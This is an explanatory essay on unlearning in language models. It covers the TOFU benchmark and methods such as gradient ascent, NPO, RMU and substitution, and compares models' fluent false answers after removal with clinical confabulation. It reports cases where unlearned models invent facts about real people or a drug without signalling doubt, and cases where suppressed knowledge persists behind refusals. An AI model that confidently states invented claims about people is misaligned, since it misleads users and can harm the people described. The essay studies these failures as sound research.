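# Why language models confabulate after knowledge removal, and what research on memory disorders predicts

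## Knowledge removal and confabulation: the basic ideas

Knowledge removal, or unlearning, means changing a trained language model so that it no longer uses or reveals chosen facts, without retraining it from scratch. A model that lacks a fact often gives a fluent false answer about it instead of answering "I don't know." Neurologists and psychiatrists see something similar in patients with damaged memories and call it confabulation.

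In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked a model what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents did for a living. Hsiao is one of 200 fictional authors in TOFU, a benchmark (a standard test) for knowledge removal. In the fictional biography, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. The model had been trained on 180 of the 200 authors, but not on Hsiao. It answered that the father was a renowned makeup artist and the mother a research scientist.

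This model was never trained on the fact, so there was nothing to remove. That makes it a reference model, one whose training left out the forget set (the material that developers want a model to lose). Researchers often use the reference model as the standard that an unlearned model should match. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade the reference model's answers about the 20 authors left out of its training. GPT-4o classed 74% of the answers as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output. Grading one model with another is a rough measure, but a removal that fully met this standard would still leave a model that makes things up.

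### How a model holds a fact, and why anyone removes one

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer y, made of T tokens, to a question x is therefore a product:

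p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

The model's weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine these probabilities. Pretraining on a vast body of text adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable, which lowers the loss, −log p(y | x). A model "knows" what Hsiao's father does in the sense that its weights give "civil engineer" a high probability after the question. The model has no entry for Hsiao that an engineer could delete, and the weights that store one fact also help store others. As a result, when Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made a model forget ten invented authors in *TOFU*, its answers about the other invented authors got sharply worse and those about real authors somewhat worse, while its general knowledge hardly changed.

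The same arithmetic explains why a model still gives an answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. After the words "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a", some occupation will be the most probable continuation, whether or not the training data contained the right one. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) attributes such mistakes to the system's design rather than to a bug. A system that works from general patterns will usually be right but will fail on content that fits those patterns poorly.

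A language model answers "I do not know" only where training has made that response likely. Whether it does so depends largely on instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with suitable responses. This tuning turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions, and developers usually add training on human judgements of the answers. Abstention means saying that one does not know instead of answering. It differs from declining a request as harmful, which a model may do while its weights still store the fact. Calibration is the match between stated or measured confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. Good calibration does not guarantee abstention, because low confidence leads to "I do not know" only if training or an added rule connects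 the two.

The motives for removal are mostly legal. Maini and colleagues consider a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on the article may answer questions about that person. The person may want the information removed and may be able to invoke a "right to be forgotten" under privacy law. Yuan and colleagues add copyright, since models can memorise protected text. Developers also want to remove hazardous information, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining without the offending documents would be the clean solution, but it is too expensive, and finding every relevant document among trillions of tokens is hard.

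Removal starts with a trained model, a forget set of material to remove, and a retain set of material to keep. Some methods only lower the probability of the old answers, while others train the model to give a stock reply such as "I don't know".

### The TOFU benchmark

For TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors, because nobody can tell where in its training data a model learned a fact about a real person, and without knowing that, nobody can build a proper reference model. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each author, 4,000 pairs in all. In a first trial with 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s, very often 1975, and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model could have guessed such details from patterns learned in pretraining, so the researchers chose each author's birthplace,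 birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a catalogue of real books.

They then fine-tuned existing models on the biographies, training them a little further on this material alone. To check that the models had learned the facts, they used ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model's answer reproduces in the same order. For Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, it rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The starting value looks high for a model that had not yet been trained on the facts, presumably because answers repeat much of the question. The reference model in the opening example likewise scored about 0.41 on authors it had not been trained on, so a model's answers can share a fair number of words with the correct ones even if it has learned none of the facts.

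The benchmark offers forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, that is, 2, 10 or 20 people. After removal, researchers test the model on the forget set, on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general world facts. For the forget set Maini and colleagues defined a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded correct answer)^(1/length)

Length is counted in tokens. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer is the same sentence with "romance" instead. A model that has learned the fact should give a ratio well below 1. If a model hasn't learned it, right and wrong answers should be about equally probable. The researchers compute the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model. They then run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov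 test to check whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. A high p-value means the test did not detect a difference between the models, and it counts as good forgetting.

This design detects masked knowledge, which a model no longer states in free answers but still shows when tested in another form. Maini and colleagues warn that a model may start answering wrongly while still assigning the old answer the same probability. However, the forgetting score does not distinguish between a model that abstains and one that makes up an answer.

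TOFU has nonetheless become the usual testing ground. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed, and *ICCU* (2026), a study of removal through instructions in the prompt, still uses it alongside WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The models learned TOFU's facts late, in five passes over a small dataset, so results may not carry over to facts that appeared thousands of times in pretraining.

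### Confabulation in patients

Confabulation is a false answer that someone gives without intent to deceive and without recognising it as false. Most clinical definitions are close to this, but Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, points out that a confabulation can be partly true, or even wholly true by luck. This would happen if a patient with no access to his own biography guessed his age correctly. Similarly, a model with no information about the author Carmen Montenegro will sometimes correctly guess that she writes historical fiction, because there are few literary genres to choose from. A correct answer after removal is therefore weak evidence that the model retained the fact, unless one knows how often a reference model guesses it.

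The classic example of a disorder that causes confabulation is Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder that results from a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. The Russian neuropsychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described the syndrome in the late nineteenth century. Patients have great difficulty forming new memories and lose some old ones, and many report events that never happened. Confabulation can also follow a burst aneurysm, a head injury or brain inflammation.

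Bernecker summarises the neurologist Armin Schnider's distinction between four kinds of confabulation. The mildest kind is intrusions in memory tests, where a patient retelling a story from the test distorts some of its details. Momentary confabulations are false but usually plausible statements that a patient makes when prompted by a conversation or some other situation. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for thirty years. When asked how he could already have four children, he replied that they were adopted, which was also false.

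Fantastic confabulations, by contrast, have no basis in reality and make no sense. In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients act on their false ideas and are also amnesic and disoriented. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after an aneurysm burst, who kept leaving therapy sessions because she was convinced that she had patients to see. A young lawyer with encephalitis searched desperately for her files, sure that she was due in court. Schnider notes that these patients' false ideas mostly go back to real experiences, often to habits.

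Many clinicians use Michael Kopelman's coarser division between provoked and spontaneous confabulations. Provoked confabulations are false memories given in reply to a question, while spontaneous ones arise unprompted, and patients may act on them. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review, traces the idea back to Karl Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 distinguished dreamlike spontaneous confabulation from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. Kopelman's division matches the finer one only loosely. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial report, equates intrusions in memory tests with simple provoked confabulations, and Henry's momentary confabulations were also replies to questions. But *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* objects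 that some confabulations fit neither of Kopelman's terms.

A chatbot's false answer most resembles a provoked confabulation. It responds to a question and gives the kind of information requested, such as an occupation when the user asks for one. It does not resemble the lawyer's confusion about where she was and what she had to do that day. A model that operates software could act on a false answer, but that alone would not make the error spontaneous in the clinical sense. The resemblance to provoked confabulation does not necessarily suggest illness, because healthy people also confabulate in this way.

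*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses this parallel to build a dataset by having people answer questions whose answers they do not know. One participant, asked about an American retirement account, made up a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65, using correct financial vocabulary. Unlike patients, these people presumably knew they were guessing, so their answers resemble those of patients in form only.

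Clinical theories of confabulation consider the judgements people make about what they know and remember, as well as the missing memory. A feeling of knowing is a judgement, made before or without recall, of whether one can produce or recognise the answer. For example, someone who cannot name a capital city may still be sure they could pick it from a list. Retrieval monitoring is checking a retrieved answer before accepting it as true. Source monitoring is judging where mental content came from, such as an event, a story or one's own imagination.

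### "Hallucination", "confabulation" and other words

Most people who work on language models call a model's fabricated statements "hallucinations". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", which describes an error in constructing an account, and claim that the word has the further advantage of not implying consciousness. That last claim is doubtful, because their short definition of confabulation is the production of a false memory, which seems to require someone who remembers.

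Pantsar and Fabry argue that "confabulation" has no settled meaning, even among clinicians and philosophers. If the term is limited to memory, they argue, a person who confabulates seems to remember an event from their own past, and a chatbot has no personal past. They add that confabulation helps people make sense of themselves and their lives in conversation, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do anything similar. The clinical literature gives some support to the objection about a personal past. According to the trial report on treatment, confabulations of memory always concern the patient's own past or future plans, which a question about a stranger's father does not.

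The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater would replace both "hallucination" and "confabulation" with "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for truth. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, argues that the label applies even when ChatGPT says something true. The label is therefore poorly suited to distinguishing removed facts from retained ones. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan object that "bullshit", too, treats software as a person.

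Researchers who use the term "confabulation" give it conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. Its example is the cancer drug sotorasib, whose target a model sometimes names correctly and sometimes gets wrong under identical instructions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite case, an answer that stays wrong under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try, with no expression of doubt. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", a category that would include the sotorasib case. They concede that the label depends on how many variants are tried, because a further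 rephrasing can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

The broader clinical sense is more useful for knowledge removal, because after a removal the model may fail to retrieve a fact under every phrasing of a question or only under some, and its false answer can look the same in both cases. But Kim and colleagues' distinction between confident error and expressed uncertainty is worth keeping. They surveyed 24 researchers who had published on hallucination, of whom 23 thought researchers should make this distinction and 4 said they had made it in their own work.

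When applied to a model, "confabulation" describes only behaviour, namely a false answer with no sign in the output that it may be false. The comparison with patients is about how a system produces a candidate answer, whether anything checks it, and what determines whether the system answers or abstains. It involves no assumptions about experience. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers in psychiatry, takes much the same position. It describes a similarity in observable behaviour, in the filling of gaps and the tendency towards a coherent story, but regards the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different. Because the mechanisms differ so much, findings about patients can suggest experiments on models but cannot replace them.

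## How facts are removed from a language model

Most removal methods fine-tune the model on a loss with two parts, which Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write in this general form:

total loss = average forget loss over the forget set + λ × average retain loss over the retain set

The forget loss falls as the model moves away from the unwanted answers, and the retain loss, weighted by λ, falls as the model preserves its other answers. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary prediction loss, −log p(y | x), or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the original model's. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which determines what, if anything, the model learns to answer instead.

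### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training lowers −log p(y | x) for each text, and gradient ascent raises it for the texts in the forget set, which is the same as lowering

L_GA = average of log p(y | x)

Reversing the training is meant to undo what the model learned from it. The formula contains only the old answer y, so any result in which y is improbable scores equally well. The model may now abstain, name another occupation or print nonsense.

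This loss has no lower bound, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple classifier to show that the gradient stays the same size even after the model has lost the answer, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the one before. The paper calls the outcome catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general abilities drop to zero and it writes gibberish. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU. After gradient ascent, a small Llama model answered a question about what Takashi Nakamura's parents did for a living by repeating the word "always". This answer scored perfectly on the usual measures of forgetting.

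Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. They adapted it from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and kept only the rejected half:

L_NPO = average of (2/β) × log(1 + (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Gu and colleagues describe NPO as inheriting gradient ascent's unbounded growth, but that is a mistake, since the loss approaches zero as p does. NPO's gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

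W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start of training, p equals p₀ and the weight is 1. With β = 1, the weight falls to about 0.18 once the old answer has a tenth of its original probability, so answers that the model has already lost have less effect on training.

The weight scales each example's gradient without changing its direction. Like gradient ascent, NPO therefore doesn't specify what the model should answer instead, although the answer is more likely to be readable. Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the retain loss while removing 10% of TOFU's authors. They were surprised that raising it from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as general ability. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves answer templates and sentence structure while NPO removes particular facts, so the model writes the right kind of sentence with the wrong names. They count this as success because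 their goal is a model that behaves like the reference model.

### Where the lost probability goes

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that training can therefore only move probability from some tokens to others, not delete it.

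In an invented example, a model is asked what someone's father did for a living, and it has four possible complete answers. It gives "civil engineer", the correct one, a probability of 0.90, "teacher" 0.06, "doctor" 0.03 and "I don't know" 0.01. If a removal method suppresses the correct answer completely and the others keep their proportions, each becomes ten times as likely, so "teacher" rises to 0.60, "doctor" to 0.30 and "I don't know" to only 0.10. The model has lost the fact, but "teacher" and "doctor" together are still nine times as likely as "I don't know", the same ratio that earlier training produced.

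*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes a method called UNDIAL, which lowers the logits of the forgotten tokens in the original model's predictions and then trains the model to match the altered predictions. Lowering one token's logit and leaving the rest unchanged raises the probabilities of all the other tokens by the same factor.

If training could adjust the four logits directly, each gradient ascent step of size η would instead lower the old answer's logit by η × (1 − its probability) and raise every other logit by η × that answer's probability. The logit of "Teacher" would rise six times as much as that of "I don't know" in the first step, and its lead would then grow, because a more probable answer gets a larger increase in the next step. The table shows the example over two deliberately large steps, with η = 10. Six steps with η = 2 give nearly the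 same result.

| Answer | Before removal | Proportional rescaling | Two steps of gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "civil engineer" | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| "teacher" | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| "doctor" | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| "I don't know" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The model ends up assigning almost as much probability to "teacher" as it did to "civil engineer", and the probability of abstaining barely rises. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives the general result, known as the squeezing effect. A step of gradient ascent always raises the probability of the most likely remaining answer while drawing probability away from the others. The effect is stronger when the target is already less probable.

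Real training departs further from proportional rescaling because it adjusts weights that many answers share. Some of the removed probability goes to other wordings of the same fact. Li and colleagues asked a model which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. Although NPO had cut the probability of the original sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English", which was still correct. On multiple-choice questions about biology, though, Gu and colleagues found that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO concentrated their first-token probability on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones.

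The retain loss probably also makes abstention less likely, although none of these studies isolates the effect. To abstain, the model has to begin its answer with "I don't know". TOFU's retain set consists of similar questions with definite answers, and training on it strengthens openings such as "Her father was a", which commit the model to naming an occupation.

### Flattening the probabilities

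Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, object that suppressing an answer does not guarantee that the model becomes less certain, since the probability may simply move to another specific token. An alternative is to train for uncertainty directly. Its measure is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is highest when all K tokens in the vocabulary are equally probable. Yuan and colleagues use this forget loss:

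L_ME = average over tokens of KL(P, uniform) = average of (log K − H(P))

Yuan and colleagues use a network with random weights as their standard, because it has no knowledge to leak and can only guess. Their loss is computed from the model's distribution over the next token and cannot fall below zero, which avoids the collapse that gradient ascent causes. They apply it to the tokens of the question as well as the answer.

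Maximum entropy lowers the probability of every token that is more probable than average. It also fully specifies the replacement distribution, which is uniform over the vocabulary, so "I don't know" is not favored over any other answer. In the four-answer example, each option would get 0.25, and a false answer would still be twice as likely as abstention. Over a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a model that fully reached the target would print random tokens, so users would at least notice that something was wrong.

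Zhai and colleagues flatten much less. They pick out the first tokens of each sensitive phrase and, at those positions, use the loss

L_local = (1/K′) × Σ (zᵢ − c)²

The sum runs over the K′ tokens with the highest logits zᵢ in the original model, and training pulls these logits towards a common value, c. A second term keeps ordinary words close to their original probabilities. This does less damage to the model's language, but it could make the output more misleading. A model might write "Her father was a" as fluently as before and then pick an occupation almost at random from the plausible ones. Someone reading the sentence would not see the uncertainty in the model's probabilities. This is an inference from the loss, and a low c complicates it by also shifting probability to tokens outside the list.

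### Randomising internal features

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, and later layers compute the answer from these representations. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the full loss as

L_RMU = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + β × ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

where h is the representation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same representation in the original model, u is a random vector of length one, and c sets how long the target vector is. The first term drags the representations of forget-set text towards one meaningless point. The second holds those of retain-set text in place, with β as its weight.

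According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), researchers set each element of the vector u to a random number between 0 and 1, then keep u fixed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) explains that a new vector at every step would pull the representations in conflicting directions, so the updates would cancel out. In an experiment with a related method, a fixed vector cut accuracy on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With a new vector at every step, the method failed to remove the knowledge.

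RMU destroys the information that later layers need to find the right answer, rather than making any particular answer less likely. Its loss doesn't include output probabilities and depends only on the layers up to the chosen one, so training leaves the later layers unchanged. Their output from a scrambled input is therefore an unintended result of their earlier training. Shkabrii and colleagues work out one consequence for an author in TOFU whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If the representations collapse completely, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model must answer both questions the same way, perhaps with the same occupation or with no answer.

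Their own method, PINT, stops short of collapse. It reduces the statistical dependence between the final layer's representations and the tokens that follow, until the model predicts the forgotten tokens no better than by guessing. The model can still give the parents different occupations. In their example, it gave the father's as actor and the mother's as literature professor. By this criterion, a fluent false answer is a success as long as it carries no information about the true one.

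### Substituting generic or invented facts

Substitution chooses the new answer in advance. Researchers write a replacement ỹ for each question and train on it in the ordinary way:

L_sub = −log p(ỹ | x)

This loss has no term for the old answer, which becomes less likely only because the new one becomes more likely. If ỹ is "I don't know", the loss trains the model to abstain, which has its own difficulties. If ỹ is a made-up fact, it trains the model to state a falsehood.

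The best-known example is *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. The paper argues against reversing the training loss, which would penalise the model for predicting the books' text. Where Harry introduces himself with the words "My name is", penalising "Harry" would damage the model's grasp of that phrase. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the original model put almost all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione". Penalising "Ron" would eventually make "Hermione" the top answer, which is also correct.

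They asked instead what a model that had never read the books would have predicted. To find out, they had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, each with a bland counterpart. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". They ran the original model on the translated text and recorded its logits for each next token. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books, to see which tokens became more likely with more exposure, and marked those tokens down:

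v_generic = v_baseline − α × max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of logits, and α was 5. In the combined method, v_baseline comes from the translated text. The top-scoring token at each position became the training label for the original text.

Training moved the model's probabilities toward the labels. At first, the model gave "magic" a probability of 0.22 and "the" 0.09 as the next word after "Harry Potter studies". After 120 steps, "magic" had fallen to approximately zero and "the" had risen to 0.57. Removing "magic" alone and rescaling the rest would have raised "the" only to 0.11. When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model replied that he is a British actor, writer and director. It said his two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. False answers are the intended result of this training, whereas they are a by-product of gradient ascent.

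Substituting invented facts gives control over the model's new answer, but it can also damage unrelated knowledge. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided each method's loss of accuracy on unrelated facts by its loss of accuracy on the target facts. For a Llama-3 model, the ratio was 0.28 with gradient ascent and 1.30 with a basic form of substitution, which means substitution did more damage to unrelated knowledge than to its target. One likely reason is that invented facts contradict each other. For example, one passage might give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Nearly half of all pairs of invented passages pushed the model's weights in opposing directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages. Ye and colleagues also found that fabrication spread to unrelated topics.

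### Does removal include admitting the gap?

Researchers disagree about whether a false answer counts against a removal method. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper about loose use of the word "unlearning", that it does not. They say removal succeeds when the updated model is statistically indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from a reference model. They accept that a reference model may give plausible false answers because it lacks the evidence, but they call this an expected consequence of removing information and "orthogonal" to the goal. In their view, requiring the model to abstain as well is a policy about outputs, which needs a different name and different tests.

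Yoon and colleagues' best argument is that a model can refuse to answer and still retain what it learned. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions copied without permission from a competitor's system, and later has to delete them. A model that merely declines those particular problems would pass most tests of forgetting, yet it might keep the general skill it gained from the solutions. Only a comparison with a reference model that was never trained on them would reveal this. The reference model also provides a standard that does not depend on anyone's view of what a model ought to say. Taken strictly, their definition even counts abstention as a flaw wherever the reference model would have guessed. They classify the methods described above as suppression, obfuscation or editing, because none of them guarantees a match with the reference model.

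Gu and colleagues, by contrast, require that the model lose the target knowledge, acknowledge its limits when asked, and give the same answer when someone rephrases the question. They class invented answers as dishonest because these mislead users more than open uncertainty does. In their example, a model made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of cardiovascular risks, after RMU was used to remove the model's knowledge of the drug.

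Yuan and colleagues make the stronger case for this side because they start with the person who asked for the removal. If the model now says false things about that person, nobody can tell whether the removal caused the errors or the model would have made them anyway. Other people may believe and repeat the errors, and the person may have to disclose the true facts to correct them, which would undermine the privacy the removal was meant to protect. Yuan and colleagues add that nobody can build a true reference model for a real system. Yoon and colleagues answer that developers should then use the best available substitute and say so, or make weaker claims. That is a fair reply to the practical point, but it doesn't address the harm to the person.

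The two sides disagree less than their definitions suggest. Gu and colleagues do not accept "I don't know" from a model that still holds the fact, and Yoon and colleagues regard abstention as a legitimate aim, though they use a different term for it. They differ over whether a developer has done enough once the model matches the reference model. That is plausibly enough in a dispute over copied training data, but it is much harder to defend for a privacy request, because false claims about the same person are themselves harmful.

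The conflict also depends on how developers train the reference model. TOFU's reference model learned its authors only from questions with definite answers, and no example showed it how to respond to an unfamiliar author. If it had also been trained to abstain on unfamiliar names, and this had generalized to new ones, a model that matched it would also have to abstain, and the two goals would largely coincide.

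## What models say after a fact has been removed

After a removal, a model may still give the right answer, give a fluent but false one, print broken text or abstain. Only the fluent false answers are confabulation. Yuan and colleagues got all four kinds from a single question, which asked for memorable books by Takashi Nakamura, one of TOFU's invented authors. After gradient ascent the model printed "Nak" repeatedly, and after maximum-entropy training it printed a long run of one Cyrillic letter. Models trained to abstain gave replies such as "I'm not sure about that topic." After NPO the model listed four titles. Two of them are Nakamura's in the TOFU biography, but "The Silent Scream" and "The Unseen Shadows" are not. A single answer can therefore include both facts that were supposed to be removed and false additions.

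False denials are easy to mistake for abstention. TOFU includes a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, who was in the retain set in this experiment. When asked who that author was, the NPO model replied that no renowned romance authors come from Kingston. Although the reply names nobody, it makes a false claim about the world, whereas "I don't know" would have described only the model's own knowledge.

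### Which methods produce which answers

Two of Yuan and colleagues' measures together help identify fluent falsehoods. ROUGE-L recall measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer. The entailment score is the share of answers from which a separate language model can infer the correct one. The team applied both to Llama-3-8B after removing what it knew about 20 real people. With NPO and an ordinary retain loss, word overlap fell from 0.81 to 0.51, while the entailment score fell from 0.69 to 0.07. Most answers still read like answers about the person, but very few were right. The entailment score also fell from 0.63 to 0.13 for people whose facts the model should have kept. Maximum-entropy training and training on "I don't know" brought both measures close to zero for the 20 people, so someone has to read the output to distinguish broken text from abstention.

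TOFU's forgetting score doesn't distinguish them either. It compares truth ratios, and a p-value above 0.05 usually counts as success. Yuan and colleagues followed a model through five rounds of maximum-entropy training on 20 authors. After the first round, it still gave the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents word for word. After the second, the only round in which it passed the test (p = 0.29), it produced a string of word fragments and error messages. Later rounds gave similar nonsense but failed badly. In another run, nine rounds of NPO on two authors gave a p-value of 0.92, although the correct answer could still be inferred from 11 of the model's 40 replies (27.5%).

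Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, counted broken text directly. They removed four real topics one after another from two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3-3B. Each topic, such as the Challenger disaster or the Salem witch trials, consisted of 25 facts. They asked about every fact in many wordings and counted it as forgotten only if no wording got the model to state it.

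| Method | Llama: gibberish answers | Llama: facts still revealed | Ministral: gibberish answers | Ministral: facts still revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.4% | 95% | 0.2% | 88% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 84.1% | 38% | 94.1% | 6% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 29% | 12.8% | 36% |
| JensUn | 77.2% | 14% | 73.2% | 4% |
| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 3% | 0.0% | 3% |

The table doesn't split the readable answers into true, false and abstaining ones, but its figures limit how many can have been true. NPO's Llama model revealed 29% of the facts under at least one wording, so at most about 29% of its answers can have been correct. Another 25% were gibberish. At least 46% were therefore readable but did not contain the fact, and most of these were presumably false, since NPO doesn't train a model to abstain. The same calculation for Ministral gives at least 51%. When asked about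 a well-known incident in the singer Britney Spears's life, the NPO model falsely named a different and more damaging one, the kind of harm that a person requesting removal would most want to avoid.

JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea", but about three quarters of the model's answers were gibberish, apparently because it had learned to start with "No" and then continued with ordinary prediction. Its reply to the same question about Spears began "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani", completing the name of a rock band, and then repeated itself. Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, produced no gibberish. It puts more weight on the first token and trains the model to switch to a complete refusal even when it has already begun an answer.

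Models sometimes give false answers to questions that don't require the removed fact. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The answer, L, can be found from the question alone. After training on a simpler dataset, in which "Challenger" occurred only in the forget set, the NPO model answered C, the JensUn model denied that the word had a double L, and the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". These models had learned to respond badly to a word, so a false answer to a question that mentions a removed topic doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

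### When the fact was never there

The effect of simply lacking a fact is clearest in a model that never learned it. Yuan and colleagues' reference model is one example, and GPT-4o classed 74% of its answers about unfamiliar authors as hallucinations. GPT-4o was told to count an answer only if it responded directly to the question and contradicted the facts in the reference answer, and not to count apologies or admissions of ignorance. The other 26% must therefore include lucky guesses and vague replies as well as any abstentions.

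Nobody had run a removal method on this model, so damage from removal can't explain its false answers. The model had been trained to answer, and lacking the fact was enough to make it answer falsely.

The last condition matters a good deal, because all 3,600 questions in the reference model's fine-tuning came with definite answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The 74% therefore applies only to one model after one kind of fine-tuning, and testing the same model before that fine-tuning would have been a useful control. But the 74% is the right baseline for TOFU, since only a higher rate after a removal would suggest that the method itself added falsehoods.

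Rathi and Radford (2026) provide evidence from pretraining, rather than fine-tuning, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights on educational web text, filtering out medical content while trying to keep related subjects such as biology. They hid the medical tokens from the model in one version, and in another the model could read them as context but was not trained to predict them. They then gave the largest models ordinary chat training and asked them common health questions.

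The filtered models scored near chance on two medical multiple-choice exams. A judge model rated their free-form answers three to four times less relevant and coherent than those of a model trained on unfiltered data, and at least ten times less correct. Rathi and Radford describe three kinds of bad answer. Some had no content, such as one that explained red eye as a condition caused by red eye. Some got stuck in a loop, such as one that called bone cysts "a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating that last word. Others were mostly coherent but entirely false. Rathi and Radford don't report how common each kind was.

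So missing knowledge can cause broken text as well as confabulation, even if the model never had that knowledge. The results probably differ from TOFU's because the gap is larger. TOFU's reference model had learned what an author's biography looks like and lacked only the details for 20 people, whereas the filtered models lacked most of the vocabulary they needed to answer. Their small size probably made this worse. Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse health questions, and the model that had never seen medical tokens learned to do so better than the unfiltered one. A model can therefore abstain on a topic it lacks knowledge of, as long as something in training connects that lack to abstaining.

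*Deep Ignorance* (2025) also trained models from scratch on filtered data, leaving out documents about a stand-in for biological threats, but its aim was to test whether the models would durably lack that knowledge. Rathi and Radford's examples are the closest evidence of what such models say when someone asks them about the missing knowledge.

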